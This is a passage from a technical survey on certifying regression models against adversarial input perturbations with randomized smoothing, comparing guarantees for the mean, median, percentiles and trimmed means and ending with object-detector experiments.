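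If the outputs have no upper limit, the mean alone doesn't limit how far an attack can raise it. Suppose a model returns 50 almost everywhere, but returns a million in a region that contains one noisy copy in a million. Its mean is 51. An attack of length 0.5σ towards that region can make noisy copies 10.5 times as likely to land there, which raises the mean to about 60.5. If the region contains one copy in 10¹² and the output there is 10¹², the mean is again 51, but the same attack can raise it to about 82. Rarer regions with larger outputs can make the shift arbitrarily large, and the user will almost certainly never sample them.

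Users can impose limits on a model's outputs by moving any output outside a chosen range to the nearest limit. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, do this for models that predict where pedestrians will walk, since positions have no natural limits. Their range runs from the smallest to the largest prediction on the training data. The bound is then valid for the modified model, but that model can never return a correct answer outside the range.

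### Tighter bounds for the mean

The bound is loose partly because it uses only the mean of the score distribution. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, give the example of a classifier whose confidence score is 0.55 on every noisy copy. Gaussian noise reaches every possible input, so the score must be 0.55 essentially everywhere and no attack can change its average. But a proof that uses only the average must also cover a classifier that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, and an attack of size 0.13σ could lower that classifier's average to 0.5.

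Kumar and colleagues therefore apply the lemma to the chance that the score exceeds each of several thresholds, and add up the results. They also allow for sampling error. With 10,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001, about 2% of the scores might be anywhere in the range, so even the constant score gets a finite radius of about 0.73σ, nearly six times the radius from the average alone. The method still needs a known range, because the unseen 2% could lie at the limits of that range.

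Knowing the variance can replace knowing the range. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* proves that if the outputs on noisy copies of the unattacked input have standard deviation s, then an attack of length r moves the mean by at most

$$s\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2} - 1}.$$

For s = 1 and r = 0.5σ, the limit is 0.53. The paper tightens it further by using the slope of the smoothed model at the input. If that slope is zero, the limit falls to 0.18.

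A mean of unbounded outputs can have a guarantee, but the user needs to know the true variance, which is hard to estimate when wild outputs are rare. In the one-in-a-million example, the true standard deviation is 1,000, but a sample of 10,000 copies would miss the wild region 99% of the time, and the estimated standard deviation would then be zero. The paper's confidence intervals rely on large-sample approximations, and the paper states that they are not strictly guaranteed to be valid for a finite sample.

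### The median and other percentiles

Chiang and colleagues remove the need for limits by applying the lemma to the chance that an output falls below a threshold. They combine the noisy outputs by taking a percentile, the value that a share p of the outputs do not exceed. The median is the case p = 0.5. Their lemma states that an attack of length r leaves the p-th percentile between two percentiles of the unattacked outputs, those at

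$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

To prove the upper limit, let t be the higher of these two percentiles. Define h as 1 when the output is at most t and 0 otherwise. Its average H is the chance that a noisy output is at most t, which is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) by the choice of t. An attack can reduce Φ⁻¹(H) by at most r/σ, so Φ⁻¹(H) is still at least Φ⁻¹(p) at the attacked input. The chance that an attacked output is at most t is therefore at least p, so the p-th percentile of the attacked outputs cannot exceed t. The lower limit follows in the same way from the chance that an output lies below the lower percentile.

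The proof does not depend on how large the outputs beyond t are. If the unattacked outputs follow a standard normal distribution and r = 0.5σ, the two percentiles for the median are Φ(−0.5) = 30.9% and Φ(0.5) = 69.1%. These correspond to output values of −0.5 and 0.5, so the median stays within ±0.5. The range-based bound for the mean would not be finite here, because normally distributed outputs are unbounded.

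No smaller interval is possible without further information. A model whose output rises linearly along one direction of the input can produce exactly these outputs, and an attack of size 0.5σ in that direction moves all of them by 0.5.

The difference is clearer with wild outputs. Suppose the ten outputs 44, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 53, 55, 57 and 520 were the model's whole distribution, each with probability 10%. Under an attack of 0.5σ, the median would stay between 48 and 53. The mean is 97, and if all outputs are known to lie between 0 and 1,000, it would stay between 36 and 212 under the same attack.

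The median stays reliable when almost half the outputs are wild, but a strong enough attack can still defeat it by making wild outputs more common. An attack of length 1.28σ can raise the chance of a wild output from 10% to 50%. The upper limit on the median is then the 90th percentile of the outputs without the attack, which lies at the edge of the wild outputs.

The interval can be wide even without extreme outputs. If 60% of the outputs are near 10 and 40% are near 90, the median is near 10 but the 69.1st percentile is near 90, so an attack of 0.5σ might move the median from one group to the other. The median is still close to a value the model produced, whereas the mean, 42, is not. Chiang and colleagues consider this an advantage when the outputs are labels or boxes, for which an average may make no sense. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) also defines a smoothed regression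 model by the median of its noisy outputs.

Adding more noise brings the two percentiles closer together, but it usually also spreads out the outputs. For a linear model, the two effects cancel exactly. More noise helps if the output fluctuates over small changes in the input, because the noise averages over many fluctuations. Bahari and colleagues note that with extremely large noise, the smoothed model would be completely stable but useless, because it would return the same prediction for every input.

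### From sorted samples to a guarantee

The lemma uses the true percentiles of the noisy outputs, which the user has to estimate. Suppose the user draws n outputs, sorts them and wants one that is at least as large as the true 69.1% percentile. Each output independently has a 69.1% chance of falling below that percentile (for a continuous distribution), so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The j-th smallest output is high enough if at most j − 1 outputs fall below the percentile. With p̄ for the higher of the two shares in the lemma, the chance of this is

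$$\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \binom{n}{i}\, \bar p^{\,i} (1-\bar p)^{n-i}.$$

The user picks the smallest j for which this is at least 1 − η/2, does the same at the lower end, and accepts a total failure probability of η. Chiang and colleagues use this method, but the sum printed in their paper runs from 1 to j, which is one term too far. The error hardly matters with thousands of outputs, but with ten outputs and j = 10 it raises the calculated confidence from the correct 97.5% to almost 100%.

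The next table shows the effect of sample size for r = 0.5σ and η = 0.05. The last column gives the typical interval for the median when the outputs are standard normal.

| Number of outputs n | Ranks that serve as limits | Interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1st and 10th | ±1.5 |
| 100 | 22nd and 79th | ±0.79 |
| 1,000 | 280th and 721st | ±0.58 |
| 10,000 | 2,995th and 7,006th | ±0.53 |
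| Unlimited | – | ±0.50 |

With only ten outputs, the limits are the smallest and largest outputs. For the ten outputs above, these are 44 and 520, so the guarantee is not protected against a single wild value as the median is. A hundred outputs are enough to restore that protection, because 21 of them then lie above the upper limit.

Chiang and colleagues certified against much stronger attacks relative to the noise, with r = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which makes the relevant percentiles 7.5% and 92.5%. They drew 2,000 outputs per image and required 99.999% confidence for each limit, so the limits are at about the 100th output from either end. If more than about 5% of the outputs are wild on one side, the interval includes some of them.

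The lemma bounds the true median at the attacked input, but the user computes a median from a finite number of outputs there. To bound this computed median, the user can apply the lemma to percentiles slightly above and below 50%. For example, the median of 2,000 outputs lies between the true 46% and 54% percentiles more than 99.9% of the time. For r = 0.5σ, replacing 50% with 54% raises the upper limit from the 69.1% percentile to the 72.6% percentile.

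### The chance that an output is acceptable

A user who knows which outputs are acceptable may care more about how often the model gives one than about how far its output can move. *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) introduced a definition of robustness that the same researchers and Farhad Farokhi later used in α-smoothing. For every attack of length r or less, the output must fall in the accepted region with probability at least P, which the user chooses. When a model returns several numbers, such as the coordinates of a camera, each must meet the requirement separately.

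They first consider one run of the model on one noisy copy, without combining any outputs. Let p_A be the acceptance probability at the unattacked input and q the same probability at the attacked one. The lemma, with h equal to 1 for an accepted output and 0 otherwise, gives

$$q \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

Setting the right side equal to P and solving for r gives the certified radius

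$$r = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(P)\right).$$

If 90% of the unattacked outputs are acceptable and the user requires P = 80%, the radius is 0.44σ. If P = 90%, the radius is zero, since any attack might lower the acceptance probability. There is no certificate for a higher P. The accepted region can have any shape, because the proof depends only on whether each output falls inside the region.

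When P is 50%, Φ⁻¹(P) is zero and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Miri Rekavandi and colleagues point out that this is the radius for a smoothed classifier with two classes, "accepted" and "not accepted". The general classifier formula gives the same result when the runner-up class has probability p_B = 1 − p_A. *TrajRS* (2026) uses this case for pedestrian prediction. Its smoothed model returns 1 if at least half of the noisy runs give a predicted path close enough to the true one, and 0 otherwise.

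A guarantee with P = 50% is weak for a single run, but it becomes useful when the user combines many runs by majority vote or by taking their median. If more than half of the outputs lie between two limits, the median does too.

The user estimates p_A by counting accepted outputs. Rekavandi and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard lower limit for a probability, computed from the binomial distribution. It is the value of p_A at which the chance of getting at least the observed number of accepted outputs equals a small chosen value, such as 5% for 95% confidence. At that confidence, nine accepted outputs out of ten give a lower limit of 0.61, which is too low to certify P = 80% at any radius. With 900 out of 1,000, the limit is 0.883 and the radius is 0.35σ, compared with 0.44σ if p_A were known to be 0.9.

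Even if all 1,000 outputs are accepted, this proves only that p_A is at least 0.997, which limits the radius for P = 80% to 1.9σ. A user who adds very little noise will therefore get a small radius unless they run the model many more times.

### Averages of bounded outputs

Rekavandi and colleagues also ask whether averaging many noisy outputs increases the chance of an acceptable answer. With many outputs, the average is approximately normal around the model's true mean at the attacked input, so it is almost always acceptable if that mean is inside the region of acceptable outputs. But both the mean and the spread depend on the unknown attack, so this result does not give a radius.

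Proofs for the mean assume that every output lies between known limits, then bound the share of outputs that can be bad before the average becomes unacceptable. Suppose the model's output without noise is 50, the accepted region is 40 to 60 and the possible range is 0 to 100. The simplest version assumes that the accepted outputs average 50. In the worst case, the rejected outputs are all 0 or all 100, and the average stays acceptable as long as at most 10/50, or 20%, of the outputs are rejected. If outputs can go up to 1,000, the tolerated share is 10/950, or about 1%.

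The binomial distribution gives the success probability for that share. The table assumes 100 outputs, each with a 90% chance of being acceptable under attack.

| Upper limit of the outputs | Rejected outputs tolerated out of 100 | Proved chance that the average is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03% |

A single output has a 90% chance of being acceptable, so averaging clearly helps in the first row. The proof guarantees almost nothing in the second row, although the model may behave the same way in both.

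To find the radius for the average, the user calculates the acceptance probability each output must have for the average to meet P, then substitutes it for P in the single-output formula. With 100 outputs, a range of 0 to 100 and P = 99%, each output needs an acceptance probability of about 0.877. If p_A is 0.9, the radius is 0.12σ. This is small, but a single output with the same p_A could not meet the 99% requirement.

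The assumption that accepted outputs average 50 is hard to justify during an attack. The theorem allows for an average that differs from 50 by a stated margin, but the user has to know that margin. Without such an assumption, all the accepted outputs could equal 60, and one rejected output above 60 would move the average outside the region.

Rekavandi and colleagues therefore propose a "discounted certificate", which drops the assumption but allows the average a wider region than the individual outputs. Suppose the range is 0 to 100, individual outputs are accepted from 40 to 60, and the average may lie from 30 to 70. Then 25% of the outputs can be rejected even if all the accepted ones are at the edge of their region. A user who cannot widen the region for the average can instead apply a stricter standard to the individual outputs. If only outputs from 45 to 55 are accepted, for example,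 up to 11% can be rejected before the average leaves 40 to 60. But this lowers p_A and may make the radius smaller than for a single output.

In their simulations, averaging without a discount gave only slightly larger radii than a single output. They attribute this to the wide output range and to how much one large deviation can shift the average. α-smoothing trims the rejected outputs instead of averaging them in, so its theorems don't need an output range.

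### How far the answer moves and how often it is acceptable

The percentile lemma limits how far the combined output can move, while the *RS-Reg* formula limits how often an output is unacceptable. The two can give different radii for the same model. Suppose the model's noisy outputs are standard normal and the accepted region is −1.64 to 1.64, which contains 90% of them.

| Guarantee | Certified radius |
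|---|---|
| A single output is acceptable with P = 80% | 0.44σ |
| A single output is acceptable with P = 50% | 1.28σ |
| The true median stays in the accepted region | 1.64σ |

The median's radius is larger than the one for P = 50% because the percentile lemma treats rejected outputs that are too low separately from those that are too high. Here each group makes up 5% of the outputs. To make the median too high, an attacker has to raise the share that is too high from 5% to 50%, and the outputs that are too low do not help. The acceptance formula combines the two groups, so its radius has to cover an attack that increases both at once. If all the rejected outputs were on one side, both radii would be 1.28σ.

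The acceptance guarantee does not limit how bad a rejected output can be. With P = 80%, up to one attacked run in five may fail, and a failure could be 61 or 5.2 million. A user for whom any large error would be a disaster needs a bound on distance, or a P very close to 1. However, a distance bound may be too wide to be useful, and the user finds out only after computing it, whereas the acceptance guarantee starts from the error the user can tolerate.

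P and η also describe different risks. P applies separately to each run of the model on an attacked input, while the failure probability η applies once, to the sample used to compute the certificate. If that sample was misleading, the stated radius may be too large for every later run.

Neither guarantee makes the answer correct. An interval around the median shows that the median is stable, but the median may still be wrong. An accepted region around the true answer would guarantee accuracy, but the user rarely knows the true answer, so in practice the region surrounds the model's own output. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* criticises *RS-Reg* and α-smoothing for centring the region on the output of the original model when the user will rely on the smoothed one. The paper warns that moving the centre to the smoothed output invalidates the proofs. This problem arises if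 the same samples determine both the centre and p_A. The user can avoid it by computing the centre from one batch of outputs and estimating p_A from another, because the acceptance formula holds for any region chosen in advance.

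## Proofs for smoothed models that use the trimmed mean

A proof for the mean needs some limit on the outputs. The median removes that need but is less precise. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues proved a guarantee that covers every trimming level between the two and needs no limit. Their proof uses only the number of unacceptable outputs, not how far out they are. This keeps the proof short but makes the guarantee pessimistic, so light trimming can look much less robust than it is.

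### Counting unacceptable outputs

Suppose a user runs the model on n noisy copies of an attacked input and trims k outputs from each end. If the accepted region is an interval and at most k outputs fall outside it, trimming removes all of them, even if they are all on the same side, so the trimmed mean lies in the interval.

Each output is acceptable with probability q, independently of the others because the user draws fresh noise for each copy. The number of unacceptable outputs therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the trimmed mean is acceptable with probability at least

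$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(1-q)^i\,q^{\,n-i}.$$

The paper expresses this sum as the regularised incomplete beta function I_q(n − k, k + 1), which standard software can compute. The table gives its value for 50 outputs and q = 0.9.

| Trimmed count k | Share trimmed from each end | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

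Without trimming, all 50 outputs have to be acceptable, which has probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The mean may still be acceptable in the other 99.5% of cases, but the proof does not guarantee this, because a single output may be arbitrarily large. Running the model more often lowers the guaranteed probability, to 0.00003 with 100 outputs. Trimming five outputs from each end matches the expected number of unacceptable ones, but 38% of samples contain more than five.

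The proof works only if the accepted region is an interval. If a user accepts values near 10 and values near 90, acceptable outputs can average to 50, which is not acceptable. Angles near 180° cause a similar problem, because 175° and −175° are only 10° apart but average to 0°. The user can avoid the problem with angles by converting every output to a signed difference from the centre of the region before sorting.

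### The least trimming that helps

In this example a single output is acceptable with probability 0.9, so trimming five outputs from each end gives a weaker guarantee than running the model once. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues therefore calculate a minimum useful trimming level. The beta function is also defined for fractional k, and the guarantee reaches 0.9 at about k = 7.3. Since their method rounds αn to the nearest whole number, they subtract 0.5 from 7.3 and divide by 50, which gives a minimum α of 0.136.

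That is slightly too low. At α = 0.136, αn is 6.8, which rounds to 7, and the guarantee is only 0.88. The smallest k that helps is 8, which requires an α of at least 0.15. In general, the correct minimum comes from rounding the crossing point up to a whole number before subtracting the half. The paper's examples, α = 0.15 and α = 0.20, meet the corrected minimum and give 0.94 and 0.99.

The rounding rule can determine whether trimming helps at all. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* reimplements the method but rounds αn down, so α = 0.15 with 50 outputs would give k = 7 and a guarantee of 0.88. Rounding to the nearest whole number can leave nothing to average, as with ten outputs and α = 0.49, which gives k = 5.

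The minimum share falls towards 1 − q as the number of outputs grows. For q = 0.9, the smallest useful k is 2 for 10 outputs, 14 for 100 and 112 for 1,000.

### From required success to certified radius

The user doesn't know q, because it depends on the attack. The certificate therefore works backwards from P, the success probability that the user requires. Let q* be the value of q at which the guaranteed success equals P. The trimmed mean meets the requirement as long as every output is acceptable with probability at least q* under attack. The single-output formula from Rekavandi and colleagues says how large an attack can be before that fails, and substituting q* for P in it gives

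$$r = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(q^*)\right).$$

The next table applies this to 50 outputs with P = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95.

| Trimmed count k | Required acceptance probability q* | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | none |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.12σ |
| 10 | 0.855 | 0.59σ |
| 15 | 0.768 | 0.91σ |
| 20 | 0.675 | 1.19σ |
| 24 (median) | 0.599 | 1.39σ |

A single output with the same p_A and P has a radius of 0.36σ, so trimming five from each end again gives a smaller radius than not averaging. Trimming gives a larger radius than a single output exactly when q* is below P. The user can therefore find the smallest useful k by setting q equal to P, without knowing the attack or p_A.

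Trimming can also remove the need for assumptions used in proofs for the mean. In the previous section's example of bounded averages, the mean of 100 outputs tolerated 20 rejected ones, which gave a radius of 0.12σ for P = 99% and p_A = 0.9. That calculation required outputs between 0 and 100 and assumed that the accepted ones averaged 50. Trimming 20 outputs from each end gives the same radius without either condition.

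In practice, the algorithm runs the model on noisy copies of the input, counts the acceptable outputs, converts the count into a lower limit for p_A with the Clopper-Pearson bound, solves for q* and computes the radius. Its answer is the trimmed mean of the outputs. If the radius is negative, there is no guarantee.

The number of outputs used to estimate p_A, N, can differ from the number averaged, n, and affects the radius separately. Suppose 95% of the outputs in the estimation sample are acceptable and the user allows a failure probability η of 0.001. With N = 1,000, the lower limit for p_A is about 0.925. Trimming 10 outputs from each end of 50 then gives a radius of 0.38σ, compared with 0.59σ if p_A were known to be 0.95. With N = 100,000, the radius is 0.57σ.

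*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes 100,000 samples and η = 0.001 as standard practice for classifiers. Even if every output is acceptable, the lower limit from N samples cannot exceed η^(1/N). At this η, the radius is therefore at most 1.50σ for 100 samples, 2.46σ for 1,000 and 3.81σ for 100,000. These caps apply even to the median of unlimited outputs.

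Voráček proposes two improvements that would also work for α-smoothing, since both change only how p_A is estimated. The first is a randomized Clopper-Pearson bound, which has exactly the stated coverage, whereas the usual version is conservative. The second is to use confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the user checks them, so the user can stop sampling once the result is clear.

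### Attacks measured in other norms

The radius above limits the Euclidean length of the attack. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues also cover attacks measured in other norms. If the input has d values and the attack changes them by δ₁, …, δ_d, its length in the ℓ_m norm is (|δ₁|ᵐ + … + |δ_d|ᵐ)^(1/m). For m = 2 this is Euclidean length, and as m grows it approaches the largest change to any single value. For m of at least 2, the certified radius becomes

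$$r_m = \frac{\sigma}{d^{\,1/2-1/m}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(q^*)\right).$$

The divisor comes from a standard inequality. Among attacks of the same ℓ_m length, one that changes every value by the same small amount has the greatest Euclidean length, and the proof has to allow for it.

The loss is severe for images. A colour image of 480 by 854 pixels has about 1.23 million values, so the radius is 33 times smaller for m = 4 and 1,109 times smaller when the limit applies to the change in each value. In the second case, a Euclidean radius of 0.59σ allows each value to change by only about 0.0005σ. Classifiers smoothed with Gaussian noise lose radius at the same rate, so trimming is not the cause. For attacks measured by the sum of the absolute changes (m = 1), the Euclidean radius applies unchanged, because that sum is never smaller than the Euclidean length.

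### The limit with many outputs

As n grows, the share of unacceptable outputs in the sample settles at 1 − q. If 1 − q is below α, trimming almost always removes all of them, and the guaranteed success tends to 1. If 1 − q is above α, the guaranteed success tends to 0. The required acceptance probability q* therefore approaches 1 − α, whatever P the user chose, and the radius approaches

$$r = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right).$$

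For α = 0.20, P = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95, the radius is 0.59σ with 50 outputs, 0.75σ with 1,000 and 0.79σ with 10,000, and the limit is 0.80σ. As α approaches one half, the last term goes to zero and the limit approaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved for a classifier with two classes.

When 1 − q exceeds α, the guarantee falls to 0, but the actual success rate may stay close to 1. Suppose α is 0.10 and 15% of the outputs are unacceptable, half of them too high and half too low. Trimming removes the unacceptable 7.5% at each end, so the average of a large sample is almost always acceptable, though the guarantee is 0.

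More outputs also help against an attacker who can try repeatedly, because P applies to each attempt separately. If P is 0.9, the probability of at least one unacceptable answer in ten attempts can be as high as 65%. With 1,000 outputs, k = 200 and q = 0.85, the proof limits the failure probability of one attempt to about 1 in 100,000. These limits assume that the attacker can't predict the noise. An attacker who knows which random numbers the defender will use could design an input that fails on the noisy copies those numbers produce.

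No trimming level gives a positive radius if half or more of the noisy outputs are unacceptable before the attack. This dependence on the underlying model may explain a result in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), which studies a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks. Smoothing with α = 0.35 or 0.49 kept the error under attack stable on one-dimensional data, even after very long training, but did poorly on high-dimensional and real data.

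### Radius against precision

With unlimited outputs, using a trimmed mean instead of the median reduces the radius by σΦ⁻¹(1 − α). The table lists this reduction alongside the trimmed mean's efficiency on normal data.

| Trimming level α | Radius lost against the median | Radius if p_A = 0.95 | Radius if p_A = 0.99 | Efficiency, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64σ | 0 | 0.68σ | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 1.28σ | 0.36σ | 1.04σ | 0.94 |
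| 0.25 | 0.67σ | 0.97σ | 1.65σ | 0.84 |
| 0.35 | 0.39σ | 1.26σ | 1.94σ | 0.76 |
| 0.45 | 0.13σ | 1.52σ | 2.20σ | 0.68 |
| 0.50 (median) | 0 | 1.64σ | 2.33σ | 0.64 |

The radius shrinks by the same amount at every value of p_A, so the loss matters most for models that are only moderately stable. A 10% trimmed mean loses 78% of the median's radius when p_A is 0.95 and 55% when it is 0.99.

On these figures, heavy trimming seems worthwhile. Raising α from 0.10 to 0.25 adds 0.61σ to the radius, and about 13% more outputs make up for the lost precision. Once n is large, extra outputs can't make up for a smaller radius in the same way. Heavy trimming is less attractive if the outputs are skewed, because trimming then shifts the answer and more outputs do not correct the shift.

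Miri Rekavandi and colleagues describe α as a smooth trade-off between certified robustness and usefulness, but only robustness appears in their formula. For a given n and P, increasing k always lowers q* and so increases the radius. A user who chooses α to maximise the radius will therefore end up with the median. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* chose between α = 0.35 and α = 0.49 in this way on synthetic functions, and 0.49 gave the larger radius in all six settings. The user has to measure accuracy separately to see whether trimming reduces it.

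### Unacceptable outputs on both sides

Heavy trimming gives a stronger certificate partly because the proof counts the average as a failure whenever more than k outputs are unacceptable. This is the right worst case only if those outputs all lie on the same side and at least one is extreme.

Consider again 50 outputs with q = 0.9 and k = 5, where the guarantee is 0.62. The trimmed mean is acceptable whenever at most five unacceptable outputs are too high and at most five are too low. If an unacceptable output is equally likely to be either, the chance of this is about 0.93.

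A user can prove a larger radius by counting the two sides separately. Let h be the larger of two shares, the outputs above the region and the outputs below it, both measured on the unattacked input. An attack of length r can raise either share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(h) + r/σ). With unlimited outputs, the trimmed mean stays in the region while this is below α, which gives

$$r = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-h) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right).$$

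If the unacceptable outputs are all on one side, h equals 1 − p_A and the radius does not change. If they divide evenly and p_A is 0.9, then h is 0.05, and the radius for α = 0.10 rises from zero to 0.36σ. This refinement follows from the lemma in the previous section and requires only a second count.

A count of acceptable outputs still ignores how far the unacceptable ones are from the accepted region. Suppose that region is 40 to 60, the acceptable outputs average 50, and one unacceptable output is left among the 40 that remain after trimming. The count is the same whether that output is 61 or 5.2 million, but the average is about 50.3 in the first case and about 130,000 in the second.

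### A bound from averaged percentiles

A different bound uses the sizes of the outputs. It is a derivation from the percentile lemma of Chiang and colleagues and not part of the α-smoothing paper. Let Q(u) be the value that a share u of the unattacked outputs do not exceed. With unlimited outputs, the trimmed mean is the average of Q(u) over all u between α and 1 − α. The lemma says that an attack of length r can raise the percentile at u to at most the unattacked percentile at Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + r/σ). Averaging both sides over the untrimmed range gives, for the trimmed mean T′ at the attacked input,

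$$T' \le \frac{1}{1-2\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{1-\alpha} Q\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)\right)du.$$

Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign gives the lower limit. Neither limit can be tightened using the distribution of the outputs alone. If a model's output only rises in the direction of the attack, every percentile shifts by the full amount, and the trimmed mean reaches the upper limit.

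For standard normal outputs, Q(u) is Φ⁻¹(u), so the expression inside the integral is Φ⁻¹(u) + r/σ, and the trimmed mean can move by at most r/σ, whatever the value of α. The table compares the three approaches for standard normal outputs, an accepted region from −1.64 to 1.64 (so p_A = 0.9) and unlimited outputs.

| Trimming level α | Counting all unacceptable outputs | Counting each side separately | Averaged percentiles |
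|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.36σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.25 | 0.61σ | 0.97σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.35 | 0.90σ | 1.26σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.45 | 1.16σ | 1.52σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.50 (median) | 1.28σ | 1.64σ | 1.64σ |

The same 10% trimmed mean has a radius of zero under one proof and 1.64σ under another. For a model with normally distributed outputs, heavier trimming therefore reduces precision without improving the robustness a user can prove with the averaged bound.

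Wild outputs change this. Suppose again that the model outputs each of 44, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 53, 55, 57 and 520 with probability 10%. The table gives the averaged bound for an attack of length 0.5σ.

| Trimming level α | Value without attack | Lowest under attack | Highest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 97 | 66 | 153 |
| 0.10 | 50.8 | 48.2 | 121 |
| 0.20 | 50.5 | 48.0 | 66.7 |
| 0.25 | 50.4 | 47.8 | 53.6 |
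| 0.50 (median) | 50 | 48 | 53 |

The attack can raise the share of wild outputs from 10% to 21.7%, so only a trimming level above 21.7% removes them all. If the wild output were 5,200, the highest value would rise to 807 for α = 0.10 and 201 for α = 0.20, but stay at 53.6 for α = 0.25. Once the trimming level exceeds the share of wild outputs under attack, more trimming adds almost nothing.

The example can include a row for the mean only because it specifies the whole distribution. With real outputs, the bound for the mean (α = 0) depends on percentiles up to 100%, and no sample can limit the highest of these. This is why the equivalent bound from Kumar and colleagues needs a known range. Any α above zero avoids this problem. For α = 0.10 and r = 0.5σ, the highest percentile in the bound is 96.3%, which a user can estimate however large the outputs above it are.

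The number of outputs needed grows quickly as α falls. Kumar and colleagues use a standard inequality, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which says that with probability at least 1 − η the observed share of outputs below any value is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2N}}$$

of the true share. The averaged bound is finite only if this margin is smaller than the share of outputs above the highest percentile used. For r = 0.5σ and η = 0.001, that takes 264 outputs at α = 0.25, about 2,700 at α = 0.10, 14,900 at α = 0.05 and 690,000 at α = 0.01. Separate binomial limits for a few dozen percentiles, of the kind Chiang and colleagues use, would reduce the last figure to a few thousand.

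The bound applies to the trimmed mean of unlimited outputs, but the user averages only n outputs at the attacked input. The same inequality can account for this second sample if every percentile is shifted by another small margin, which must be less than α. Very light trimming therefore also requires the user to average many outputs, so that the margin is small enough.

### Models that return several numbers

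If a model returns several numbers, α-smoothing trims each one separately and gives each its own guarantee. With P = 0.9 for each coordinate, three coordinates might all be acceptable at once only 70% of the time, and six only 40%. For a joint guarantee of 90%, a user with three coordinates can require P = 0.967 for each. With 50 outputs, k = 10 and p_A = 0.95 for every coordinate, this reduces the radius from 0.59σ to 0.47σ. The reduction disappears as n grows, because the limit doesn't depend on P. The user also has to divide the failure probability η among the coordinates, since each needs its own estimate of p_A.

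The median bounds of Chiang and colleagues are easier to combine. Their limits on the edges of a box all hold at once, apart from sampling error, so the team can check the worst box that satisfies every limit.

Trimming each coordinate separately can also produce an answer that the model would never give, because the values that remain for different coordinates may come from different runs. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, avoid this by treating each output as a whole. They return the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. If a ball of radius R around the original answer still contains more than half of the outputs under any allowed attack, the answer can move by at most 2R. The smallest ball for the attacked input has radius at most R, and it must overlap the ball around the original answer because it contains at least half of the attacked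 outputs and the other contains more than half.

Kumar and Goldstein's method works for any output with a suitable measure of distance, including images and sets, and it tolerates a minority of extreme outputs. But the bound is loose when the output is a single number. For standard normal outputs and an attack of 0.5σ, R is about 1.02, so the bound is ±2.04, compared with ±0.5 for the median. In practice they approximate the smallest ball by choosing the output with the lowest median distance to the others, which raises the bound from 2R to 3R.

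### What the accepted region surrounds

The accepted region in α-smoothing surrounds the original model's output, but the user relies on the smoothed model's output. If the region is 50 ± 10, the trimmed mean could be 41 without an attack and 59 with one, and both would satisfy the guarantee. The certificate therefore allows the smoothed output to change by up to twice the stated tolerance. The chance that both outputs are acceptable is at least 2P − 1, or 80% for P = 0.9.

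Noise can also move the outputs away from the centre of the region. In one example from *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, a model estimated a person's age from a photograph as 26.55 years, but its average output on noisy copies was 28.24 years, with a standard deviation of about one year. With a tolerance of five years, the region extends only 3.31 years above the noisy average. If the outputs were normal and the user knew p_A exactly, the median's radius would be about 3.4σ. If the region were centred on the noisy average instead, the same outputs would give a radius of about 4.9σ.

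Computing the centre from a separate batch of outputs, as in the previous section, also works for the trimmed mean. The answer computed later will still differ slightly from the centre because it comes from different noise. The averaged percentile bound doesn't require choosing a centre, because it compares the trimmed mean under attack with the distribution of the model's unattacked outputs.

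## Experiments on certified regression models

A certified radius depends on how a model behaves on noisy inputs, which can only be determined by experiment. Most published experiments use the median or a trimming level close to it, so there is little evidence on light trimming. In these experiments, the accuracy lost by adding noise is usually far larger than the differences between averages.

### Object detectors

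In 2020, Chiang and colleagues ran an early large test of median smoothing on object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in a photograph. They tested their main detector, YOLOv3, a popular model at the time, on 5,000 images from MS-COCO. They used the demanding settings from the section on the median, with r = 0.36, σ = 0.25 and 2,000 noisy copies per image.

A detector returns a varying number of boxes in no fixed order, which makes the median hard to apply. The first box may surround a dog on one noisy copy and a car on the next. The team therefore grouped the boxes by label and by region of the image, sorted them by position within each group, and took the median of each coordinate. They also removed most of the added noise with a denoising network before running the detector.

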